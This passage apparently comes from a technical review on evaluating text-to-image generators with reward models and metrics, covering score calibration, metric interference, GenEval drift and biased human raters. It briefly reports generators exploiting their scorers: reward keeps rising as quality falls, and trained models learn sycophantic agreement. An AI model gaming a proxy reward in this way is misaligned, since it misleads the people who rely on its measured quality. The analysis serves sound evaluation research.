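Comparing two generators on the same prompts is safe because the difference between their average scores is the average of r(A's image, p) − r(B's image, p), and c(p) cancels in each term. Best-of-N selection and pair accuracy are safe for the same reason. If the two averages come from different prompt sets, their difference also includes the average of c over one set minus its average over the other, and training determines neither. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". If a generator scores higher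 on animation than on photographs, training alone gives no grounds for concluding that it is better at animation.

### How much the constant matters in practice

A real network cannot have an independent constant for each prompt, because all prompts share its weights. Its training also starts from a model that encodes much about images and text. The level of its scores may therefore carry information that the training objective does not require.

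Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on reward models for text. They pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts, kept the 30% of the pool with the highest scores, and looked up human ratings of their helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. For the six main models, the kept answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice and 3.73 for a perfect one. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which removes c(p) without changing any ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a model trained on pairwise choices. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected that.

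Fixed thresholds did worse. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the data kept 26 to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46 to 60% of the answers in a related dataset. Those answers came from other sources and may have been better, so the shift may not all be error, but the scores alone don't show how much of it is.

Pair accuracy does not reveal the problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without this information had higher pair accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected answers rated 0.118 points lower.

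For images, the evidence is less direct. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) had several generators make 20 images for each of 50 prompts and scored them with PickScore. The prompt affected the range of scores more than the choice of generator did. They interpret this as evidence that some prompts are harder to illustrate. The same pattern would appear if PickScore added a different constant to the scores for each prompt, and one cannot distinguish the two explanations from the scores alone.

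Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, held the image fixed and changed the prompt, the comparison that ordinary preference training leaves out. A scorer should rate the correct caption above a wrong one. On Winoground, whose captions describe the same things in different arrangements, PickScore did so 54.6% of the time and HPSv2 54.2%, where guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 reached 66.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues take to be its base model, reached 83.4%. Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL as the base, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The free constant cannot explain all of these low scores, because CLIP was trained to tell captions apart and still got only 55.4%.

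As a remedy, Su and colleagues add training pairs that share an image but differ in the caption, so that c(p) no longer cancels. These pairs made up about 24% of their training data, and the resulting scorer predicted human choices about as well as HPSv3 did (66.3% against 66.8% on ImageReward's test set). However, the added pairs do not put all prompts on one scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that, in general, scores are comparable only between items that training comparisons connect. In Su and colleagues' mixture, the captions and the ordinary prompts come from separate collections, so most prompts remain unconnected.

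### Scorers with other scales

The argument covers the preference models PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3. Other scorers have a level that comes from somewhere else:

| Scorer | What sets the level | What a cut-off refers to |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | The cosine between image and text | An angle, which may mean a closer match for some prompts than for others |
| VQAScore | The probability of "Yes" | The model's confidence, which may be too high or too low |
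| LAION-Aesthetics | Ratings that people gave | A predicted rating, on scales that differed between collections |
| Multimodal judge asked for a mark | The wording of the request | A mark, often one of only a few that the judge uses |

Regression on ratings determines the constant because it penalizes the squared gap between score and rating, and adding c(p) to a correct score increases that gap. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), a 10, the top of the aesthetic scale, stands for an art piece. A fixed level can still be wrong, but people can check it against new ratings.

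Scores from an LLM judge have a different weakness, which is that they can be too coarse to separate two answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score text answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking directly which answer was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%.

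Developers do not always choose the loss that would fix the level of the scores. Kirstain and colleagues tried a loss closer to CLIP's original objective, but the resulting model predicted users' choices with a pair accuracy of only 65.2%, significantly below PickScore's. Rejecting that loss was sensible for a model that has to predict choices within a prompt.

### Mean score and win rate

Even on a shared set of prompts, win rate and mean score can favor different generators. Suppose generator A beats generator B by 0.1 on seven of ten prompts and loses by 0.4 on the other three. A wins 70% of the prompts, but its mean score is 0.05 lower, since (7 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.4) / 10 = −0.05.

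The 70% figure counts each higher score as a certain vote. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A has a 52.5% chance of winning a rater's vote on each of the seven prompts and a 40.1% chance on each of the other three, so its expected share of the votes is 48.8%. Here the mean better indicates what people would choose.

The model with the higher mean reward does not always get more votes. If model A beats model B by 0.5 on nine prompts and loses by 6 on the tenth, A's mean is 0.15 lower, but A should expect 56% of the votes. A larger gap on the tenth prompt would lower A's mean further, but A can lose at most that one prompt's votes. A gap of 6 means that nearly every rater would choose B's picture. It doesn't show that they like it enormously more, because the same gap can arise when A's picture has one small fault that everyone notices.

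*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes win fractions, preference-model scores and Elo ratings (the system used for chess players) as conceptually interchangeable, with one unit of score equal to about 174 Elo points. This conversion is correct for a single score difference, where one unit means a 73% chance of winning. But the average score difference over many prompts doesn't determine the average win rate, because the sigmoid that converts score differences to win probabilities is curved.

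Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the better measure. They set two conditions for an evaluation based on preference data. First, when there is only one prompt and each generator has only one possible output, a generator's score must rise with the chance that people prefer its output to its opponent's. Second, prompts, outputs and opponents must count in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that the only measures meeting both conditions are averages of h(chance of winning), where h is any strictly increasing function. The ordinary win rate is the simplest of these.

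Mean score also belongs to the family, up to a constant, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is true, which is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under the model they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time, and real raters may not. Win rate avoids this assumption when it comes from human votes, but it depends on the opponent, so win rates against different opponents are not comparable. Reporting both figures, along with the distribution of the gaps across prompts, lets readers see whether a few prompts decide the result.

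### What a reward needs and what a metric needs

The free constant does no harm in training. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that r and r′ lead to the same optimal policy, and many training methods discard the constant anyway. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had the generator FLUX.2-dev make 24 pictures per prompt and subtracted their average reward from each picture's reward before adjusting the generator's weights.

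Random errors on individual outputs also matter less when benchmarking models than when choosing among answers to one prompt, because a benchmark averages them out over thousands of prompts. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of four captured 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would bring. Landesberg adds that overall correlation can still be appropriate if the goal is only to benchmark models. However, when two generators receive the same prompts, any agreement between the judge and the labels about which prompts are hard cancels out of the comparison.

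Averaging scores over many pictures reduces random errors but not consistent ones. A scorer may be too noisy to pick the best of four pictures and still rank generators correctly, while one that judges individual pictures more accurately may get the ranking wrong because most of its errors favour the same generator. Using a scorer as a reward adds another problem, because training pushes the generator towards any picture the scorer overrates, including kinds that no rater saw.

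### Metrics in a trench coat

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text already knew much of this. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that these researchers and the builders of reward models develop much the same tool under different names and repeat each other's mistakes. Early work on text generation used metrics of overlap with a reference text as rewards, and the generators learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. Researchers who later worked on human feedback largely ignored that history.

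Gehrmann supports the claim with a citation analysis. He took up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, which gave about 10,000 citations per field per year, and used keywords to sort the cited papers. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields. Almost 40% of the citations in papers on reward models were to their own field, compared with 15 to 20% in papers on metrics. The keywords for reward models included "policy" and "reinforcement", so the 40% probably includes general work on reinforcement learning, but this does not as easily explain why so few citations crossed between the fields.

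In the first of two experiments, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark. The task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher.

| Accuracy (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
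| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Gehrmann stresses the results for translations out of English, where the small metric scores highest for Chinese and nearly ties for German. It scores lowest on translations into English from both languages, and its average over the four columns is also the lowest (68%, against 72% for GPT-4o). The table shows that the benchmark lacked an obvious baseline, but not that the old metric is better overall.

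The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries. Gehrmann asked general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its source article. Their answers correlated with the human judgements at 0.42 to 0.50, while a dedicated metric trained on the same kind of data reached 0.59. Two of the general models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time, so the models evidently relied on similar cues. Both experiments tested prompted general models, and neither included a reward model trained on preferences. Models released since may have closed the gap.

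Gehrmann thinks builders of reward models could learn from metrics research to define each quality clearly, handle ties better, and check whether the size of a score difference means anything. They could also learn to test separately how well a scorer ranks single outputs and how well it ranks whole systems, since success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Metrics researchers could in turn replace old scorers sooner, as builders of reward models do. However, Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that reward models and metrics cannot replace each other.

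### Judging a generator by the scorer that trained it

A simple model, s = q + e, explains why. Here s is the score, q is quality and e is the scorer's error. Selecting or training for a high s raises both q and e, because the procedure uses only their sum. If q and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, selection that raises the average score by 1 raises average quality by only 0.5.

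A second scorer whose errors are uncorrelated with the first scorer's would show the correct gain of 0.5. But if its errors vary as much as the first scorer's and have a correlation of 0.6 with them, it will show a gain of 0.8, which looks like independent confirmation but is 60% too high.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured this effect in machine translation and called it metric interference. They had a translation model produce 20 candidates for each sentence, used a metric to choose one, and scored the results with several metrics. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks that learned from human ratings, and chrF counts the character sequences shared with a reference translation. For English to Chinese:

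| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each neural metric shows a clear gain when it is used to choose the output, while the other shows a slight loss. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean people prefer the new system over 90% of the time, but they consider that figure an overestimate here. Interference was weaker when a metric was used only to filter the training data. Nearly all the metrics showed that filtering helped, but each tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection, so nobody could tell which filter was best.

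Related metrics were affected too. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, a system that had used COMET to choose its outputs came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, which was based on two other metrics, CometKiwi and MetricX, but not in the human ranking. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses the scores of other metrics to predict what the COMET score would have been without interference. The corrected scores agreed with human rankings barely better than the uncorrected ones did (0.8278 against 0.8277 over all systems, and 0.6846 against 0.6775 among the strongest).

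Some researchers evaluate with different scorers from those they use for selection or training. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric only for selection, five others for reporting, and human ratings for one language pair. For image generation, *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) trains on CLIPScore and reports ImageReward and PickScore, with a further BLIP-based score to offset biases specific to one architecture. This precaution is sensible because PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore all have the same type of image network in the versions that *ReNO* (2024) uses. PickScore is therefore a poor check on a generator trained to raise its HPSv2 score. The BLIP-based ImageReward is a better check, although its prompts and some of HPSv2's came from the same collection.

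Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on either PickScore or their own reward model, and in both cases the reward kept rising after quality had begun to fall. They then combined the preference reward with checklists for each prompt. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the resulting models beat the original generator 66% of the time with the team's reward model and 63% with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 57% and 62%. The Gemini results are less independent, because Gemini models were also used to write the checklists and choose which training checkpoint to report.

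The best check was a comparison by people on Arena, a website where users vote between two images without knowing which generators made them. The trained FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of the votes between them. Those voters had no part in choosing the checkpoint, but Ban and colleagues had trained their reward model on about five million earlier votes from the same site. So the result is good evidence of what Arena's users prefer, but weaker evidence of what other people prefer.

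## Agreement with human judgement, and how it decays as generators improve

The simplest test of a scorer is pair accuracy, the share of output pairs on which it gives the higher score to the output people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. Even an ideal scorer falls short of 100% because people disagree with each other, and the size of the gap depends on how researchers collect the labels.

A scorer can match individual raters more often than they match each other without being a better judge than a person. Suppose 70% of raters would choose the first of two pictures. Two random raters make the same choice 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a scorer that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random rater 70% of the time. If the label is the majority vote of three raters, the vote goes to the first picture with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so the same scorer reaches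 78%. In Wu and colleagues' HPSv2 test set, raters agreed on 65.2% of the pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. If raters split in the same proportion on every one of those pairs, the best possible accuracy against a single rater would be about 78%.

Comparing generators requires a second kind of agreement, on how they rank. For every pair of generators, researchers check whether the one with the higher average score is also the one people prefer. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the scorer and people put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

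### What researchers ask the raters

Both kinds of agreement depend on the question raters are asked. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) showed 25 volunteers pairs of pictures and asked separately which had better visual quality and which better matched the prompt. EPIC is a method that generates and edits pictures until they pass a list of automatic checks. On 200 prompts, it won 54.1% of the votes for prompt match against the plain output of the same generator, with ties counted as half, and 51.3% of the votes for quality. VQAScore also rated EPIC higher (0.896 against 0.856), while ImageReward and HPSv3 rated it lower. A researcher who asked only about prompt match would therefore judge VQAScore the best of the three metrics, but the votes on quality were so nearly even that they hardly distinguish the metrics.

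The same study compared EPIC with another system, T2I-Copilot, and HPSv3 scored EPIC almost 2.5 points higher on average. For a single pair of pictures, a gap that size would predict that 92% of raters prefer EPIC. People chose EPIC's picture 52.0% of the time for quality and 47.7% for prompt match. None of the vote differences was statistically significant, so the votes don't show which system is better, but they rule out a lead as large as HPSv3's average suggests. A few prompts with very large gaps could have produced that average.

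Whether a metric agrees with human judgement also depends on how people's answers are counted. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), raters marked whether each requirement in a prompt was met. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large met more of the individual requirements than FLUX.1-dev (67.8% against 67.0%), but FLUX.1-dev satisfied more prompts in full (15.3% against 14.3%). A metric that ranked Stable Diffusion higher would therefore agree with the raters only if individual requirements were counted. The difference in fully satisfied prompts is only about four prompts, so another set of images might well reverse it.

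### A test on recent generators

For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 text-to-image pairs from generators that include Stable Diffusion 3.5, Imagen 4, GPT-image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. To remove easy pairs, they had nine multimodal judges compare each pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Three professional raters then compared the images in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generator had made them. Hu and colleagues dropped a pair if the ratings were more than four points apart, if their average fell near the midpoint, or if the majority vote was a tie. About half of the rated pairs survived, and the raters agreed 95.3% of the time on those pairs.

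| Scorer | Pair accuracy (%) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0 | Alignment score |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | Preference model |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 | Preference model |
| VQAScore, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 | Alignment score |
| PickScore | 58.6 | Preference model |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | Preference model |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | Preference model |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | Multimodal judge |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | Multimodal judge |
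| GPT-5 | 70.5 | Multimodal judge |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | Multimodal judge |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | Multimodal judge |

These figures are lower than the same scorers would get on ordinary pairs, because the first filter removed the pairs that are easiest to get right. For example, a scorer that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 58% of hard ones would score 76.5% on an even mix, but 58% after the filter. The second filter raised the raters' agreement by removing close calls, where people's own verdicts are uncertain. The 21-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the raters was therefore measured on pairs that divided the models but on which people largely agreed, and it may be much smaller on other pairs.

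The filter may also have affected the ranking in the table. It removed the pairs on which the nine judges agreed most firmly, and those judges included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro or the preference models. Hu and colleagues argue that nine varied judges and a 90% threshold keep this bias small, which is reasonable, but small differences between judges in the table still deserve some caution.

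Training on human choices helps. PickScore beats CLIPScore by 7.6 points, and UnifiedReward beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, by 9.4. Hu and colleagues suggest that the preference models still trail the best judges because they learned from the output of older generators. Model size may explain the gap equally well. Qwen3-VL-8B, a judge of about the same size as HPSv3, reaches 59.4% with a prompt alone, so only much bigger models have a large lead. Su and colleagues found that HPSv3 scored 66.8% on ImageReward's test set, but those pairs are older and were also chosen differently, so the result doesn't rule out either explanation.

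For someone who wants to compare generators, one breakdown is more useful than the overall figure. More than half of the pairs consist of two pictures from the same generator, and every leading judge did worse on those:

| Judge | Same generator (%) | Different generators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1 | 71.0 |

The left column is the better guide to best-of-N selection, and the right column is the better guide to benchmarking. Some of the advantage in the right column may come from differences in the generators' visual styles. If one generator usually makes the better picture, a judge can do fairly well by favouring its style, but this would fail on prompts where that generator did worse than usual.

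Hu and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts usefulness by having seven judges choose among eight candidates per prompt. The judges with higher accuracy chose better candidates (the correlation was above 0.8). With GPT-5 choosing, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of complex prompts, rose from 73% to 79%. Each benchmark's own metric measured these gains, so for images they are not direct evidence of what people would prefer.

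The top scores changed little in results from later in 2026. *RubricRM* (2026) reports 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same as for its predecessor. It also reports that some GenAI-Bench pairs have mismatched images or wrong labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 73.9% on the original pairs and 84.8% on a verified subset, so faulty labels may account for much of the judge's apparent error. Verification may also have removed close calls, which would raise the score even if their labels were correct. Among small judges, *AutoRubric-T2I* reaches 62.5% with an eight-billion-parameter model and written criteria derived from 256 preference pairs. Stronger general models released since then may do better.

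A single accuracy figure also averages over different abilities. *MJ-Bench* tested judges separately on prompt match, image quality, safety and bias. Small CLIP-based scorers did better than open multimodal judges on prompt match and quality, but worse on safety and bias. GPT-4o had the best average, but on the newer benchmark it is level with HPSv3, and the open Qwen3-VL-32B is ahead of both. Testing each ability separately is still worthwhile. *MJ-Bench* also found that multimodal judges were more accurate and stable when they gave feedback in words than in numbers, which is a drawback when the result has to be reported as a number.

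### Noise shrinks a lead, bias can reverse it

An accuracy of 58%, about PickScore's on this benchmark, sounds too low for ranking anything, but it can be enough. Suppose people prefer generator A's picture to generator B's on 60% of prompts, and the scorer makes errors equally often in both directions. It picks A on 58% of the prompts where people prefer A, and on 42% of the prompts where they prefer B:

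0.60 × 0.58 + 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.516

A still wins, but its margin over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 1.6. Detecting a margin this small takes more prompts. With n prompts, the standard error of the scorer's win rate is about 0.5 / √n, so 1.6 points equals two standard errors at roughly 3,900 prompts.

Now suppose that B's pictures have a certain gloss, and that the scorer's bias towards it moves 3% of all verdicts from A to B. The scorer picks A on 48.6% of prompts, and B wins. More prompts now make matters worse:

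| Prompts | Chance that the unbiased scorer puts A first | Chance that the biased scorer puts B first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A researcher with 10,000 prompts would report a tiny confidence interval around the wrong answer.

This bias barely changes pair accuracy. If the moved verdicts are typical of the scorer's verdicts for A, about two thirds of them were right before the move and one third were wrong, so moving them lowers accuracy from 58% to about 57%. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the two scorers would be practically indistinguishable.

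Asking the scorer again does not remove the bias. Hu and colleagues had judges give up to nine verdicts on the same pair and took the majority. The GPT and Gemini models gained only about one percentage point and the Qwen3-VL models gained nothing, so most of their errors recur every time. These errors may or may not favour one generator, and checking requires human verdicts on pictures from the generators being compared. Researchers can also use those verdicts to correct the score, unless the raters share the bias, as they may with attractive faces.

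### How GenEval drifted from human judgement

GenEval, a popular benchmark for prompt match, shows one-sided errors building up in practice. It has 553 short prompts, such as one for a photo of three apples. An object detector looks for the requested objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a calculation on the objects' bounding boxes checks their positions. The score is the percentage of pictures that pass. Unlike a preference model, GenEval does not draw on people's choices between pictures.

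Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human annotations of pictures from eight generators released over about three years. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well formed. The second question was included only to stop picture quality from affecting answers to the first. All three people agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

| Generator | GenEval (%) | People (%) | People minus GenEval |
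|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

The gap between GenEval scores and human judgement is about 3 points or less for the two oldest generators and 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Papers that use GenEval usually report improvements of 2 or 3 points. Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap "benchmark drift", because the scorer stays fixed while the pictures it scores change.

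Even when GenEval came out, its verdicts on individual pictures matched people's only 83% of the time, on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and two other sources. Its average score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still close to people's because wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out. They no longer do for recent generators, because most of the errors are now wrong failures.

The detector is a large part of the reason. It was trained on COCO, whose photographs usually show a dining table from above, surrounded by chairs or people. It finds the tables in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures, which look much like that, but misses Bagel's table, which looks different. The box calculation and colour check have also had faults from the start. The box calculation can fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much, and the colour check is unreliable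 for objects with holes in them. These faults affect a generator's score more when it nearly always draws the right objects, because more of its pictures are correct and can be wrongly failed.

In this table, GenEval's ranking has held up better than its scores. The ranking agrees with people's on 25 of the 28 possible pairs of generators, a Kendall's tau of 0.79. Two of the three reversals involve Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is first in the human ranking and third in GenEval's. Its human score is only 0.7 points above Qwen-Image's, so that reversal could be chance, but it is 5.4 points above Bagel's.

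The agreement disappears when a language model first adds detail to each prompt, as many developers now do. For the six generators whose training included such prompts, GenEval and people agree on the order of only 8 of the 15 pairs, a tau of 0.07. People score the four newest generators between 94.8% and 96.7%, so some of these pairs are close to ties. Their GenEval scores span 7.6 points, which a reader would naturally take for real differences.

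A later check fits this explanation. GenEval failed 227 of the pictures made with EPIC, and Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look at them again. It judged that 190 of them, or 83.7%, met the requirements after all. The disagreements covered every category:

| Category | Failed by GenEval | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours on two objects | 90 | 75 |
| One colour | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
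| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

If those verdicts are right, EPIC's GenEval score of 90% should be about 98%, before any correction for pictures that wrongly passed. This result supports the human audit but cannot replace it, because nobody audited the passes, a model did the judging instead of people, and all the pictures came from one method that had already run its own checks on them.

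### Drift in newer scorers

Agreement with human judgement still decays when the detector is replaced with a model that can answer questions about pictures. For their new benchmark, Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three such models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. They measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a picture people judged correct gets a higher score than one they judged incorrect. Each model agreed well with people on generators that were already out when it was released, and progressively less on later ones.

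Their alternative, Soft-TIFA, asks a separate question about each requirement. The prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. The method takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for each question, then combines the probabilities using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Suppose the pigs are standing still, so the probability for jumping is 0.02, and the other four probabilities are 0.95. The arithmetic mean is 0.76, which reflects that most requirements are met. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product, is only 0.44 because one very low probability reduces it much more.

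With Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three models, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reaches an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Its agreement with human judgement also falls less than VQAScore's on generators newer than the model behind it. Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions depend less on the overall look of a picture, though they accept that Soft-TIFA may drift too as generators change further. The comparison also favours Soft-TIFA because its questions come from the same templates as the benchmark's prompts.

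High AUROC is weak evidence that a metric's scores are at the right level. People judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fully satisfied 31.0% of the new prompts, but the geometric version of Soft-TIFA gives it an average of 44.6, which is 13.6 points higher. The excess is 2.7 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 7.0 for Qwen-Image, so the error is again largest for the generator that people rate highest. This exaggerates the best generator's lead, whereas GenEval's error hid it. Soft-TIFA still orders 26 of the 28 pairs of generators as people do.

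Preference models can keep up with improving generators by training on newer pictures. Ban and colleagues trained their scorer on Arena votes from April 2025 to June 2026, which cover more than 100 generators. PickScore's raters saw pictures from only a handful of generators, all from 2023 or earlier. Scores from before and after retraining aren't comparable, so researchers who report them have to rescore the old pictures. Retraining also assumes that votes from different months reflect the same standards.

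### Whether people's standards move

People who have grown used to better pictures may judge the same picture more harshly. The best evidence on this concerns text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed language models. The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and involved only models whose versions never changed. Voters could pick an answer, declare a tie or say that both were bad.

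For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder questions from users could have produced the same trend. Chen and colleagues had no access to the text of the prompts, but adjusting for labels of language, topic and difficulty left a rise of 1.63 points. The rise was 1.30 points on easy English prompts with a single question. Changes in who voted do not explain the trend either. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the rise for the same identifier was 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some may cover several people, and it is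 unclear from the data whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change on average, give or take about 2 points. In the months after May 2023, when there were few votes and models, that share had dropped to 9.4 points below its starting level, so the evidence for stability comes mostly from 2024.

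If people judge pictures in the same way, old choices between pictures keep most of their value as training data, while old ratings out of ten lose it. This would favour the pairs used to train PickScore and HPSv3 over the absolute ratings used to train the LAION-Aesthetics predictor. No comparable study has tracked people's choices between the same pictures over time, and those choices could also change, for instance if people tire of a glossy look that once impressed them.

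Changes in people's standards do not explain the GenEval result. Kamath and colleagues collected human verdicts on old and new generators in the same study, so a harsher standard would have lowered people's scores for all of them. A harsher standard would, however, affect comparisons between those scores and human ratings from 2023.

Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they used pairs without that model to estimate the monthly change in harshness, then subtracted this change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. For pictures, the equivalent would be to have every new group of raters judge a fixed set of old images along with the new ones.

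## When the human raters are biased too: attractive faces

Researchers who check a scorer against people's choices count every mismatch as the scorer's mistake. This is fair only if people choose based on the quality researchers want to measure. When a picture shows a face, people also respond to how attractive the person is, so a scorer that also favors attractive faces can match their choices more closely while measuring quality less well.

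### Predicting a biased rater

Suppose raters respond to an image's quality, q, and also to an attribute, a, that has nothing to do with quality. The weight b is how much the attribute counts for them. Under the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = sigmoid([q(x) − q(y)] + b × [a(x) − a(y)])

A scorer predicts these choices perfectly only if its score differences equal the expression inside the sigmoid. For any one prompt, its score must therefore be q + b × a, plus a constant. If two images are equally good, the q terms cancel and the scores differ by b × [a(x) − a(y)], so the scorer has the raters' full bias.

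Pair accuracy can even be higher for the biased scorer. Suppose two portraits have attractiveness 0.8 and 0.3, and b is 1. The second portrait is slightly sharper, which gives it a quality advantage of 0.2. The expression inside the sigmoid is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so 57% of raters choose the first portrait. A scorer that measured only quality would pick the second and agree with 43% of them.

Collecting more votes does not remove a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect of such a bias for raters of text whose judgement shifts under stress. They have not shown that this shift occurs, and their numbers are only illustrative, but the algebra applies to any shared bias. If a fifth of the votes come from affected raters, and each of those votes is 15 percentage points more likely to go to one kind of answer, that kind's share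 of all votes rises from 50% to 53%. A well-fitted scorer then gives it an advantage of ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12, and collecting more votes would only make the estimate of the 53% more precise.

A better analysis of the votes cannot fully separate bias from quality either. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) give each rater a separate bias and prove that the votes determine only the differences between the raters' biases. Suppose the votes fit a bias towards attractive faces of 1.0 for one rater and 0.4 for another. They fit equally well if attractiveness adds 0.4 to an image's true quality and the biases are 0.6 and zero. The paper calls setting the raters' shared level of bias a normative decision.

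Human raters are also biased when they judge text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that assertive wording affects how people mark errors in language models' answers, and that people prefer more assertive answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who favour answers that agree with the user, and concludes that a reward model can learn to reward agreement even when the training data covers both sides of an issue.

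### A test with real photographs

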